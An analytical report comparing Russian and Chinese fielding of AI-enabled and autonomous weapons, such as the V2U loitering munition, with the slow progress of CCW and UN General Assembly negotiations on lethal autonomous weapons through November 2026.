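# Russian and Chinese Fielding of AI-Enabled Weapons Compared with the Pace of International Arms-Control Talks

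## What is being compared: weapons, stages of deployment and negotiating forums

Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once activated, identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, though states still disagree on the exact wording of the definition. Diplomats have met in Geneva since 2014 to discuss whether LAWS need their own rules. Over the same period, Russia and China have been developing AI-enabled weapons, a broader class that includes any weapon using machine learning or similar software for at least one task, such as navigation or target recognition, whether or not a person approves the strike.

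Many people who follow both processes expect the weapons to arrive first. Swiss diplomats, speaking also for Germany, warned in December 2021 that technical progress might overtake the talks, according to the German magazine Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. Nearly five years later, on the day a Geneva conference extended the talks by two years, Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Campaigners share this concern. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), an Amnesty International official urged governments to open negotiations before the weapons become entrenched in military practice.

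The claim that deployment will outpace the talks can mean that armies will have autonomous weapons in service before states agree what an autonomous weapon is, or before they agree what nobody may do with one. Either could be true without the other. A ban does not need a separate definition. The first protocol to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which the Geneva talks take place, is a single sentence prohibiting any weapon whose primary effect is to injure by fragments that X-rays cannot detect. The amended protocol on landmines has fifteen numbered definitions ahead of its restrictions, according to the Red Cross committee's edition of the treaty, ICRC's *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2004). States can also agree on a description without agreeing on limits. In September 2026 government experts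 reached consensus on elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) without settling whether it would bind anyone, the Turkish broadcaster A News reported.

Both claims need to be more precise before anyone can test them. International humanitarian law, the existing law of armed conflict, already applies to every weapon, so "limits" has to mean prohibitions or restrictions that states write specifically for autonomous weapons. The claim about definitions is also slightly circular, since nobody can show that a LAWS entered service before states defined LAWS without using some definition to identify the weapon. One can avoid this by first describing what a given weapon does, task by task, and then asking which definitions would cover it.

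### How control passes from the pilot to the machine

Picture a small drone with an explosive charge, and an enemy howitzer hidden at the edge of a wood some kilometres behind the front.

With remote piloting, a soldier flies the drone by video the whole way, finds a howitzer on the screen and steers into it. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) sets out a four-level scale for unmanned systems from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Remote piloting is the lowest level, at which a human operator continuously controls the vehicle from another location. If the enemy jams the radio link, the soldier loses the drone, and jamming over the Ukrainian front is close to constant.

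Automatic navigation keeps a drone on its route, even under jamming, by comparing the camera's picture of the ground with stored images of the terrain. A soldier still finds and attacks the target. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), estimates that drones with AI-enabled navigation often need one or two attempts per target, compared with the eight or nine that crews had needed.

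Machine-vision terminal guidance steers a drone through the last part of its flight. A soldier marks a target, such as a howitzer, on the screen, the software stores its image and locks on, and the drone keeps homing even if the target moves or the control link fails. These drones cannot tell one type of target from another by themselves and rely on a person to do so, according to *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a June 2025 assessment by the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group.

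In the last step, the drone selects and attacks a target that no person has marked or approved. A soldier loads a set of target types and launches the drone towards a wood. If the software finds a shape that it rates as likely enough to be a howitzer, the drone dives at it. The soldier may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when, or where. A drone working this way is a lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS). A drone that proposes a target and waits for a click is not one under the usual definition, although an approval given in two seconds may provide little human control.

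Armies automate drone tasks one at a time, and a drone can be very advanced at one task and very poor at another. *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, an April 2026 article in the Ukrainian outlet Euromaidan Press, draws on more than a dozen interviews with developers, soldiers and analysts. They said that navigation, object recognition and targeting assistance were each available and increasingly common at the front, but that no weapon yet combined all three without a human pilot. An officer of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told the outlet that AI-assisted drones in battlefield tests regularly missed targets that human pilots spotted. Snow can confuse a model trained on bare ground, and Russian crews have put tyres and fresh paint on parked aircraft so that they no longer match stored images.

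Autonomy and AI are also separate properties. A landmine explodes without anyone's approval but contains no AI, while a remotely piloted drone may use machine learning for many functions even though its pilot makes every decision about force.

AI decision-support software analyses data and recommends targets or plans to a human commander, who decides whether to order a strike. It does not belong on this ladder. It needs a lot of well-organized battlefield data. Ukraine has such data in systems like Delta, its battle-management platform. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War told Euromaidan Press that Russia was trying to build an equivalent and was behind. A commander who accepts every recommendation may exercise less judgement than a pilot who picks one howitzer and lets the drone finish the flight. The definition of LAWS covers neither case, since a person has chosen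 the target in both.

A witness on the ground may be unable to tell terminal guidance from an attack that no person approved. In both cases, a drone with no radio signal can dive on a vehicle. The difference is whether a soldier picked that vehicle beforehand, and the wreck may hold no trace of that choice.

### Six stages from idea to battlefield

A weapon's capability is separate from how far an army has got in adopting it. Six stages of deployment are enough to sort most of the evidence. In both claims, "in service" means the fifth stage.

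| Stage | Evidence that would establish it | What that evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Doctrine, speeches, articles in military journals | Whether anyone has built anything |
| Prototype | A working example, with test footage or results | Whether it works away from the test site |
| Demonstration | A showing to outsiders at an exercise, arms fair or parade | Whether software or a hidden pilot did the work; at a parade, whether the software exists |
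| Purchase | A signed contract or a record of delivery | Whether the product met the specification |
| Fielding | Operational units holding the weapon: unit photographs, training records, captured stock | Whether those units use the autonomous functions |
| Combat use | Wreckage, intercepted weapons and footage, ideally from more than one side | How often it happens, and who chose the target |

A request for proposal, the published document in which a military asks companies to bid, is not yet a purchase. It is good evidence that someone in the military wants a system and has some money for it, but it may equally be evidence that the military does not have the system yet.

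The stages need not come in order, either. An army at war can send a few prototypes to the front before it has bought any in quantity, so that combat use precedes fielding. The Los Angeles Times reports that activists see something similar with autonomous weapons now. They say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in some conflict zones, but without any widespread rollout.

Russia's V2U is a loitering munition, an explosive drone that can circle an area before diving on a target. Ukraine's military intelligence directorate first spotted it in September 2024 at a "Tanker Day" event in Kazan, according to the Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). This was evidence of a demonstration rather than deployment, since the photographs showed cadets from a local tank school, not an operational unit, with what appeared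 to be the drone. Ukrainian analysts later examined intercepted V2Us, which is evidence of combat use, and found computing hardware able to run target-recognition software but none of the communication parts an operator would need. On that basis CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, published in the same month as the Ukrainian interviews, judged that Russia had "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system in combat. The uncertainty is mostly about the autonomy. The evidence that Russia flies the V2U in combat is fairly secure, but the claim that no person picks its targets is inferred from missing parts and observed behaviour, and the people whom Euromaidan Press interviewed evidently did not think anyone had fielded such a system.

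### Where states negotiate, and how they decide

The CCW is a framework treaty with separate protocols attached, each dealing with one kind of weapon or hazard. There are five protocols so far, and 128 states have joined the convention. Under Article 4, a state must consent to at least two protocols and may leave the rest, so membership varies by protocol. *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a page by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), lists 126 states as parties to the convention in July 2023 but only 97 as parties to its protocol on explosive remnants of war. A new protocol on autonomous weapons would enter into force six months after the twentieth state accepted it, and it would bind only the states that had accepted it.

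Under Article 8 of the CCW, any party may propose a protocol at any time, and a majority of at least eighteen parties is enough to make the UN convene a conference. Adopting the protocol there is harder, because CCW states decide by consensus. Ebo and Prizeman (2026), two officials of the UN disarmament office, explain in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* that consensus means the absence of a formal objection. It is weaker than unanimity, since a state can dislike half a text, put its reservations on the record and still let it pass. It also gives every state what critics call a de facto veto. A single delegation can block a decision, and other governments that quietly agree with it can avoid objecting openly.

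Most of the drafting on LAWS takes place in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which CCW states set up in 2016 after three years of informal meetings. Despite its name, the group is open to delegations from any CCW party, and states outside the treaty, international organizations and NGOs can attend. The GGE cannot make law. It writes reports and draft text, which it must adopt by consensus, and sends them to the parties' annual meeting or to a Review Conference. For 2024 and 2025, its task was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to a UNODA meeting page. "Instrument" is the CCW's neutral word for a future agreement, and the phrase allowed states that want a treaty and states that reject one to work on the same text.

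The consensus rule shapes the text before any state formally objects. *CCW Report*, written by campaigners at the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, says that at the August 2024 session the chair's fourth draft dropped references to "nominal human input" and "human intervention" although most delegations supported them. Panama's delegate complained of giving preference to "one very small group of states". That complaint can be right, and a defender of the rule could also be right to answer that wording the major military powers reject is not worth much in a treaty about their weapons.

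CCW states review the whole treaty every five years at Review Conferences, where they can decide to open negotiations or adopt a protocol. The seventh, in November 2026, extended the GGE's work to 2028 and left the legal form of any instrument undecided.

The First Committee of the UN General Assembly also deals with disarmament, but every UN member has a seat there and the members vote. Ebo and Prizeman count 49 votes on the 63 draft proposals that the committee adopted at its eightieth session, plus 160 more on single paragraphs. On 29 October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. Five voted against, including Russia, and nine abstained, including China, according to the Mexican newspaper Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. Three weeks later, a proposal to launch negotiations failed in Geneva, where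 decisions require consensus.

Under consensus, every state knows it can block a text, so the least willing state has little reason to bargain. Under majority voting, its objection is only one vote against. The Arms Trade Treaty went through both procedures with the same text. In March 2013 North Korea, Iran and Syria objected to it at a conference that worked by consensus, and the president ruled that the conference could not adopt it. On 2 April the General Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3.

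A General Assembly resolution is only a recommendation, and a treaty adopted by majority vote binds only the states that join it. The Assembly can also launch negotiations under its own voting rules, as it did for the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, which passed with 122 votes in favour although none of the nuclear-weapon states took part in the negotiations. Majorities do not always use this power. A December 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons won 166 votes but set up only informal consultations, because a few states, notably the United States, strongly opposed a mandate for treaty talks, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). The date on which states are considered to have agreed therefore depends a good deal on the forum.

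The remaining route is a voluntary declaration, in which governments announce principles, such as keeping humans in control of the use of force, and promise to follow them without any legal duty. A political declaration has been among the GGE delegations' options since at least 2018, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Before the 2026 conference, Washington proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument, according to The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*. Such texts are quicker to agree because they commit states to less, but they can fail to restrain the states that matter. When UN members adopted a voluntary framework on managing ammunition stocks, Russia dissociated itself from the result and later told a meeting that it had no intention of complying.

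### Why Russia and China

Russia and China both develop AI-enabled weapons, and both sit in the CCW, where either could block an agreement, but the evidence about them differs greatly. Russia is fighting a large war in Ukraine, and Ukrainian engineers take apart the Russian drones that come down on their side of the front and publish what they find. Evidence about Russia is therefore concentrated at the combat end of the scale, and much of it comes from Ukraine, which has good reason to alarm its allies. Russia has said less and less about its military AI since 2022, according to Euromaidan Press.

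China is spending billions on the same technology but is not testing it in combat. The public evidence consists largely of requests for proposal from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), weapons on parade and foreign governments' assessments, and most of it concerns what the PLA wants or is willing to show. A count of reported autonomous attacks would put Russia far ahead, but part of that lead would exist only because Russia is at war. The war also changes the weapons, since Russian and Ukrainian engineers turned to machine vision partly because jamming kept cutting pilots off from their drones. For a Chinese drone, the best evidence available to outsiders may be a signed contract followed by photographs of the drone with a named brigade, but neither would show how its software copes with a jammed link or a howitzer under a camouflage net.

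## The negotiating record from 2013 to November 2026

### Mandates from 2013 to 2023

In November 2013 the members of the CCW agreed to hold an informal meeting on LAWS the following year, only to discuss the questions the technology raised. Experts met for four days in May 2014 and for a week in each of the next two springs. They had no authority to draft rules, but at the last meeting they recommended a more formal group. The Fifth Review Conference set up the GGE in December 2016, and the group first met in November 2017.

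In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, which the CCW's members endorsed that November. The principles mostly repeat existing law. Under them, international humanitarian law applies fully to LAWS, people remain responsible because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and a state developing a new weapon must check whether international law would forbid its use. The principles did not require any army to give up a weapon, and they have been more useful as a source of agreed wording. When delegates argued over legal reviews in September 2026, Britain went back to the 2019 principle on them.

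By the Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, many states wanted a treaty, but the conference could not agree to open negotiations. It gave the GGE ten more days of meetings in 2022 to "elaborate" possible measures. In November 2023 the CCW's annual meeting gave the GGE a more specific task, which was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (quoted in the record of a later meeting, United Nations, 2025) and to report to the next Review Conference in 2026. Norway's delegate later cited that phrase, pointing out that states had asked for the elements of an instrument and not just general thoughts on LAWS.

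The group spent thirty days in formal session on this task, ten in each year from 2024 to 2026, and the chair also held many informal consultations. Organizers had cut the CCW's 2025 annual meeting from three days to one, and it lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. Delegates skipped the general debate and fixed the GGE's dates for 2026.

### The chair's rolling text

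Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, chaired the GGE for all three years. At its second session of 2024 he introduced a "rolling text", a single draft that he revised as the talks went on. On 8 September 2026 he told the committee preparing the Review Conference that he had built it from proposals states made at the first session. His account is in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript that the UN made with speech-recognition software and does not treat as an official record. Names are garbled, and the letters of sub-paragraphs are often missing.

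Delegates worked through the draft in sections called boxes. States sent In den Bosch wording and told him what they could not accept, but he wrote the text and could revise a box in the middle of a session, as he did with the first box in September 2025 (Varella, 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*). In many disarmament talks, delegations put so many disputed phrases in square brackets that the draft becomes hard to read. The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) had only one phrase still in brackets.

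That version opens with a warning that no part of the text had reached consensus until all of it had. Under this rule, governments could concede a point provisionally and take it back if the rest of the package disappointed them. Any government could also reopen any paragraph in the final week.

Support for opening negotiations grew in the meantime. At the September 2025 session, 42 states declared that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. According to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, the number had passed 70 by August 2026, including 66 CCW parties, just over half of the treaty's 128 members.

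In den Bosch issued another rolling text on 5 June 2026 and turned it into a draft final report on 7 July. A revised draft followed on the morning of 3 September, and the group adopted its report the next evening.

### What the set of elements contains

The elements begin by describing LAWS and stating that international humanitarian law applies to them, then cover prohibitions, human control, risk reduction and accountability. None of them is binding. The GGE recommended only that the Review Conference endorse them, "without prejudice to the result of future discussions".

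The December 2025 draft had four prohibitions. First, states could not use LAWS that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate, or cannot be used lawfully for some other reason. Second, they could not use LAWS if the effects of an attack could not be anticipated and limited as the law requires. Third, they could not direct LAWS at civilians or civilian objects. Fourth, they were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS incapable of lawful use, except for small numbers kept for training and for developing countermeasures. The first three restate rules that the law of armed conflict already applies to all weapons. The fourth goes furthest because it covers manufacturers and arms exporters as well as commanders.

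Two of the four, the first and the one protecting civilians, seem to have survived. France and Spain both told the preparatory committee that the adopted text keeps the "two-tier" structure, in which states prohibit some systems and regulate the others. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) was less satisfied, because the elements do not include the ban it had wanted on autonomous weapons that target people.

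Human control took up more of the group's time than anything else. The December draft required "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed ways for states to secure it. A person in a responsible chain of command would assess what the law requires. Commanders would limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. The system could not change its mission significantly without human intervention, and it would need to be able to self-destruct or be switched off in time. For the drone sent towards a wood to look for a howitzer, an officer might allow one strike, on artillery only, in that wood and within half an hour, but would still not choose the howitzer.

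The adopted phrase is "control and human judgment". A speaker from Nottingham University objected that, with "human" moved, the word no longer qualified "control". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that people exercise the control. Italy noted that people may exercise it directly or indirectly. In the draft of 3 September the chair also added the words "as feasible" to the next paragraph. Sri Lanka asked him to remove them, fearing that a commander could cite the pace of battle as a reason for not exercising judgement at all.

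Türkiye joined the consensus but gave its own interpretation, recorded in a United Nations transcript of 4 September. It said the references to control create no standard beyond existing law and do not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. If other governments read the text the same way, few will have to change how they operate. The ICRC made the related complaint that the GGE had restated general principles without turning them into operational guidance for the people who build and use these weapons.

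On risk reduction, the December draft asked states to review new weapons for legality before fielding them, to test them in realistic simulations and to train operators. It also asked them to guard against bias in the software, for instance from unrepresentative training data, and against automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too much. The adopted measures cover the weapon's whole life. In den Bosch told the committee that they are based on a requirement that people can understand the use and likely effects of LAWS in different circumstances. An earlier version had asked states to ensure that people did understand them, but he softened it on 3 September because understanding is difficult to guarantee.

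The section on accountability was less contentious, perhaps because it follows the 2019 principles closely. Under it, states, parties to a conflict and individuals stay responsible for their decisions and cannot transfer that responsibility to a machine. The December draft also obliged states to suppress violations and to have effective internal procedures for investigating incidents. In den Bosch had trimmed the investigations paragraph by September to avoid dictating internal matters to governments. France later listed the practical side of accountability among the subjects that still needed work.

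### The last week of talks, 31 August to 4 September 2026

In den Bosch explained his revised draft paragraph by paragraph on the Thursday morning, according to the United Nations transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). At least eight delegations said that day that they could accept it as it stood: Bulgaria, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Greece, South Korea and Ukraine. Norway's delegate compared it to a "razor-thin landing zone" and warned that his government would find it hard to accept the text if anyone weakened it further.

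The group adopted a weaker text the next evening. The table below shows the main changes. Its column on the adopted text is based on what delegations told the preparatory committee four days later.

| Provision | December 2025 | Draft of 3 September | Adopted 4 September | Who objected in open session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No making, stockpiling or transfer of LAWS incapable of lawful use | In | Out | Out | Delegations that the chair did not name |
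| No use where effects cannot be anticipated and limited | In | In | Out | United States (wording) |
| The word "prohibited" in the bans on use | In | In | Apparently replaced by "must not" | Russia, with sympathy from India |
| Legal review of existing weapons after modification | In | In | Out | United States and, probably, Russia |
| Human approval before a system changes its mission limits | In | In | Out | Unclear |
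| Predictable, reliable and traceable systems | Out | In | Out | Unnamed delegations; Britain disliked "traceable" |

The first deletion was the chair's own decision. Some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and he thought "should" might weaken duties that states already have, so he removed the paragraph and left the subject to future negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Chile, Cuba, Germany and New Zealand regretted this in open session. Germany said it would still treat production and transfer as an integral part of any negotiation.

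The ban on weapons with unpredictable effects was still in the draft on Thursday but was later removed. According to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon, the American delegate said his government had consistently raised technical concerns about this ban and the ban on attacking civilians, and that both overlapped with neighbouring paragraphs. He was partly right, since a weapon whose effects can never be limited is already inherently indiscriminate. But the paragraph also covered weapons that are lawful in one place and not in another. A drone that hunts vehicle shapes may pose no problem over an empty steppe but could easily break the law over a road full of refugees. Brazil and the ICRC complained about the removal.

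Russia also made a request that looked smaller, to replace "prohibited" with "must not be used" for certain kinds of LAWS. Its delegate called the change stylistic. In den Bosch agreed that the substance would hardly change, and UN General Assembly resolution 80/57 uses the same wording. Norway, Switzerland, Cuba, Austria, Panama and Peru still resisted, because the CCW exists to prohibit and restrict weapons and its preamble uses those words. On Friday Türkiye listed the paragraph among those that used "must", which suggests that Russia got the wording it wanted or something close to it.

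The provision on reviewing modified weapons mattered more. It would have required an army to check a drone's legality again after, for example, giving it new software that recognizes lorries as well as tanks. The United States said it could not accept the sub-paragraph. Russia called a sub-paragraph of the same provision redundant and wanted it deleted. The transcript does not show which letter Russia named, but Ukraine's remarks suggest it was this one. Ukraine had spent part of the previous day rebutting the argument that reviewing modified weapons merely repeated the duty to review new ones, according to the United Nations transcript of 2 September. Britain had tried to save the provision by limiting it to changes with a "material" effect. After the adoption, the American delegate listed the review of modifications among the topics on which the group had needed more time.

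The fifth change is hard to attribute to any government. On Friday afternoon Türkiye was still explaining how it read the paragraph on systems that alter their own mission limits. The following week Norway and France said the report did not include the limits on such alterations, so the paragraph was probably removed in the last few hours.

Brazil's delegate objected to the removal of references to reliability, predictability and traceability, saying they had been in every previous version of the rolling text, but the December 2025 version does not contain them. Ireland more accurately traced them to the chair's text of 5 June 2026. The group therefore dropped wording that the chair had added or restored within the previous nine months. In den Bosch acknowledged that some delegations did not consider these to be agreed terms in the law of armed conflict. Britain's narrower objection was that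 engineers use "traceable" to refer to reconstructing how an AI system reached its output, not to finding the responsible officer.

Some changes weakened the text, but the wording on legal reviews became stronger. In December, the text said that states "should" conduct these reviews, and by September this had become "must", though only in accordance with obligations that each state already had. References to ethical considerations disappeared, which Ireland and Panama regretted.

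Austria's delegate told the preparatory committee that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes to the table at the last minute, but she did not name them. Press reports have singled out the United States and Russia, but Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which draws on the Swiss broadcaster RTS, does so for their opposition to a binding treaty, not for cutting the elements. The transcripts partly support blaming them for the cuts, since both governments asked for cuts on the Thursday, in one case probably to the same clause. They did not act as a bloc, however. After the United States objected, the chair removed a phrase saying that humanitarian law applies "regardless of the technology used", which Russia wanted restored. India and Türkiye also sought changes.

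Much of the final bargaining has no public record. Delegates discussed the paragraphs on human control in informal talks on Thursday evening, and the group held no formal session on Friday morning. That afternoon In den Bosch proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic pretence that lets a meeting run past its deadline, and to reconvene at half past seven. The text was not yet public when the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement the next day, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

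### Votes in the General Assembly, 2023 to 2026

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to autonomous weapons in 2023. Each autumn its First Committee votes on a draft, and the full Assembly then votes on it, usually in December. The figures below give votes for, votes against and abstentions.

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views |
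| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Informal consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | CCW states to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiation" |
| 2026 | 163–5–9 | Vote due after the committee stage | Negotiation of an instrument |

The size of the majority has barely changed, while the resolutions have become more demanding. A yes vote in 2023 committed a government to little more than a report. The 2025 text, which Stop Killer Robots (2025) welcomed, named negotiation as the next step, and the 2026 text called for it outright. Some abstentions and absences change from year to year for reasons that have little to do with weapons, so the small drop in the 2025 committee vote does not show that support was fading. The full Assembly vote made up the difference a few weeks later.

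The votes make it harder to argue that the demand for rules comes from a handful of activists.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

Before the Seventh Review Conference met on 16 November, Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore had circulated a paper saying that states could continue deliberating as before, give the GGE a mandate to negotiate, or use other routes, such as the amendment procedure in Article 8 of the CCW. Brazil, Ireland and New Zealand ruled out another round of the existing mandate. Panama doubted the value of repeating ten years of discussion and proposed no more than five meeting days if states could agree on nothing else.

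Others wanted more time for technical work. India supported further deliberation in which states would also compare how they apply the agreed elements at home. The United States asked for a multi-year mandate, more meetings, and subgroups on particular legal or technical questions. Singapore's delegate acknowledged that many regard a binding treaty as the gold standard but said that a premature one would not deserve that label. He argued that the treaty would hardly be effective if the states best able to develop and operate LAWS stayed outside it.

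Seven states proposed treaty negotiations, but the proposal failed. The talks ran past their deadline into the early hours of Saturday 21 November. The conference then gave the GGE 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. A binding protocol is one possible form, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations had refused the verb "negotiate". Participants settled on "develop", or "elaborate" in the version that he and UN officials used in English. The two-year term was longer than the one year that campaigners had sought, in a request published by Human Rights Watch and two other groups, and shorter than the five-year process that Washington had suggested before the meeting.

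It is less clear whether the conference formally endorsed the set of elements. The GGE had recommended that it do so, and Russia, India and others had supported this before the conference, but the Anews and Yeni Şafak reports on the outcome mention only the mandate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that procedural disagreements had kept the conference from reviewing how states implement the convention. Those disagreements could also have affected other parts of its closing documents.

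Nakamitsu and Thöni both called the outcome a "significant achievement". That judgment is reasonable given the previous thirteen years of talks. The GGE, whose last task was to list the elements of an instrument, must now produce one. States have also put the instrument's legal form on the agenda, whereas the 2023 mandate barred the group from prejudging it. Nakamitsu stressed that the path to a binding treaty remained open. If the conference had failed, the GGE would have had no mandate after 2026, and three years of work might have gone to another forum without some of the governments whose weapons it concerns.

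The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument, and regarded the conference as a missed opportunity. Stop Killer Robots described the mandate as watered down. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch said it did not set out the steps needed to adopt new rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026, but the conference failed to meet that goal.

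Whether a group "develops" or "negotiates" a text matters less than either camp sometimes implies, because delegations will argue over the wording in much the same way and any one of them can block the result. The greater weakness is that no government has committed to accepting a treaty at the end. A government opposed to binding rules can take part for two years, help shape the document and then refuse to give it legal force. Türkiye said in September that the GGE's work should not be the basis for a binding instrument, and the United States and Russia also oppose one.

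Much of the work under the new mandate carries over from the old one. Norway wants the next round to settle the measures that the GGE dropped, and the ICRC wants to add the two bans it proposed, on unpredictable systems and on systems that target people. The United States wants to state more precisely how existing law applies. In 2027 the GGE will have to take up these demands and the question of whether the result will be a treaty, which it avoided for three years.

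## What Russia and China say in the talks and how they vote

The GGE works by consensus, so either Russia or China alone could block its instrument. Russia has voted against all four General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons since 2023, and China has abstained on all four. These include the October 2026 resolution, which has so far passed only the First Committee. Russia must object to more than treaty talks, since the 2023 text asked for little beyond a report. China's abstentions are harder to interpret because its vote stayed the same as the resolutions became more demanding.

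In October 2026 Russia, the United States, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted no, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia abstained.

### Russia's case against new rules

Russian diplomats set out their position most fully in the autumn of 2026. One addressed the committee preparing the Review Conference on 8 September, and the session is transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Oleg Postnikov, who heads the foreign ministry's department for non-proliferation and arms control, gave a longer version in an Interfax interview dated 18 October, *Олег Постников*.

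They start from the position, which hardly anyone disputes, that international humanitarian law already applies in full to autonomous weapons. Postnikov stressed that its requirements fall on people, not weapons, so a commander cannot escape them by handing a task to software. An officer who sends a drone into a wood without taking feasible steps to find out whether refugees are sheltering there already breaks the law. Postnikov also cited the duty to review new weapons under Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. On this view, a new ban would either repeat existing law or forbid something it allows, and the ban's supporters would have to justify that.

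Russia's delegate said in September that he had seen no convincing arguments for preventive restrictions. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, explained the position in Kommersant's *Машинальный ответ*. He said Moscow does not oppose rules as such, but fears that limits aimed at "killer robots" would also catch highly automated weapons that armies already have. It wants states to agree on what the rules would cover before setting a date for signing. Kozyulin cited the Arms Trade Treaty as a warning, saying that governments adopted it hastily in 2013 under public pressure and that it changed little in practice.

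The worry about scope is legitimate, because a careless definition could cover the guns that defend ships against incoming missiles, which must fire too quickly for someone to approve each shot. But Russia's diplomats have raised it in a way that makes it hard ever to resolve. Postnikov praised the September report for containing the first working definition of LAWS and said that it fully reflected Russia's priorities. In the same interview he said that states could not discuss further regulation of military AI until they had agreed on terms, including "artificial intelligence" itself. He was answering a question about military AI in general, where states have agreed on much less. Still, LAWS can be defined by what the weapon does, without defining AI. In November Konstantin Vorontsov, who led the Russian delegation, again listed terminology among the main tasks ahead.

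Russia also argues that autonomy may spare civilians. The delegate said LAWS could significantly reduce the harmful effects that humanitarian law is meant to limit, and Postnikov mentioned their speed and their ability to analyse large amounts of data. Greater accuracy could reduce harm, because a drone that hits a howitzer on its first attempt avoids the damage that earlier misses would have done. But that accuracy comes from better navigation and terminal guidance, which work just as well when a soldier has picked the target. To justify weapons that choose their own targets, Russia would have to show that the software chooses better than the soldier, and its delegate offered no evidence of this. CSIS researchers think Russia has probably already used a weapon that chooses its own targets, and CSIS reports that Russia kept refining the V2U despite civilian casualties.

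Russia accepts the principle of human control and wants each state to decide what form it takes. Postnikov added that control need not be direct. Some latitude makes practical sense, since no single procedure would suit both a torpedo and a small quadcopter. But a state that writes its own standard would almost always meet it, and other governments would have nothing to measure its conduct against.

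Russia has held this position since at least 2018, when its foreign ministry told the newspaper Kommersant that existing norms were sufficient, according to Meduza's *Сторонники запрета боевых роботов не получили поддержки в ООН* (2018). At the 2021 Review Conference the head of Russia's delegation, Vladimir Ermakov, said that existing law applied fully to LAWS and needed no adaptation, according to TASS's *МИД*. Vorontsov used almost the same words five years later. Ermakov also objected to treating humanitarian concerns as an "absolute imperative" for restricting conventional weapons, and he opposed new expert work on anti-vehicle mines and any CCW discussion of explosive weapons in populated areas. Russia's position on LAWS is therefore part of a general resistance to new CCW rules. It predates both the first sighting of the V2U and the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, though the war has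 given Moscow more reasons to hold it.

### Drafting changes in September

Russia's delegates argued against a treaty and also worked on the text of the elements. Human Rights Watch (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text by insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. Besides the cuts to predictability and traceability, it says the changes removed references to design and development and narrowed the text from international law as a whole to humanitarian law. The narrowing could matter outside war zones, because human rights law also governs force used by police and border guards.

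RBC-Ukraine alleged in late September that American and Russian delegates spent about fifteen hours amending the draft and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. Russia's requests in open session were narrower, and the informal talks left no public record that could confirm the allegation.

### Observers and the agenda in November 2026

On 11 November, Russian foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova said that Russia's priority at the Review Conference was a new mandate for the GGE that suited everyone. She called both talk of restrictions and immediate treaty negotiations premature, according to Interfax's *В МИД РФ надеются на согласование в Женеве аспектов степени контроля*.

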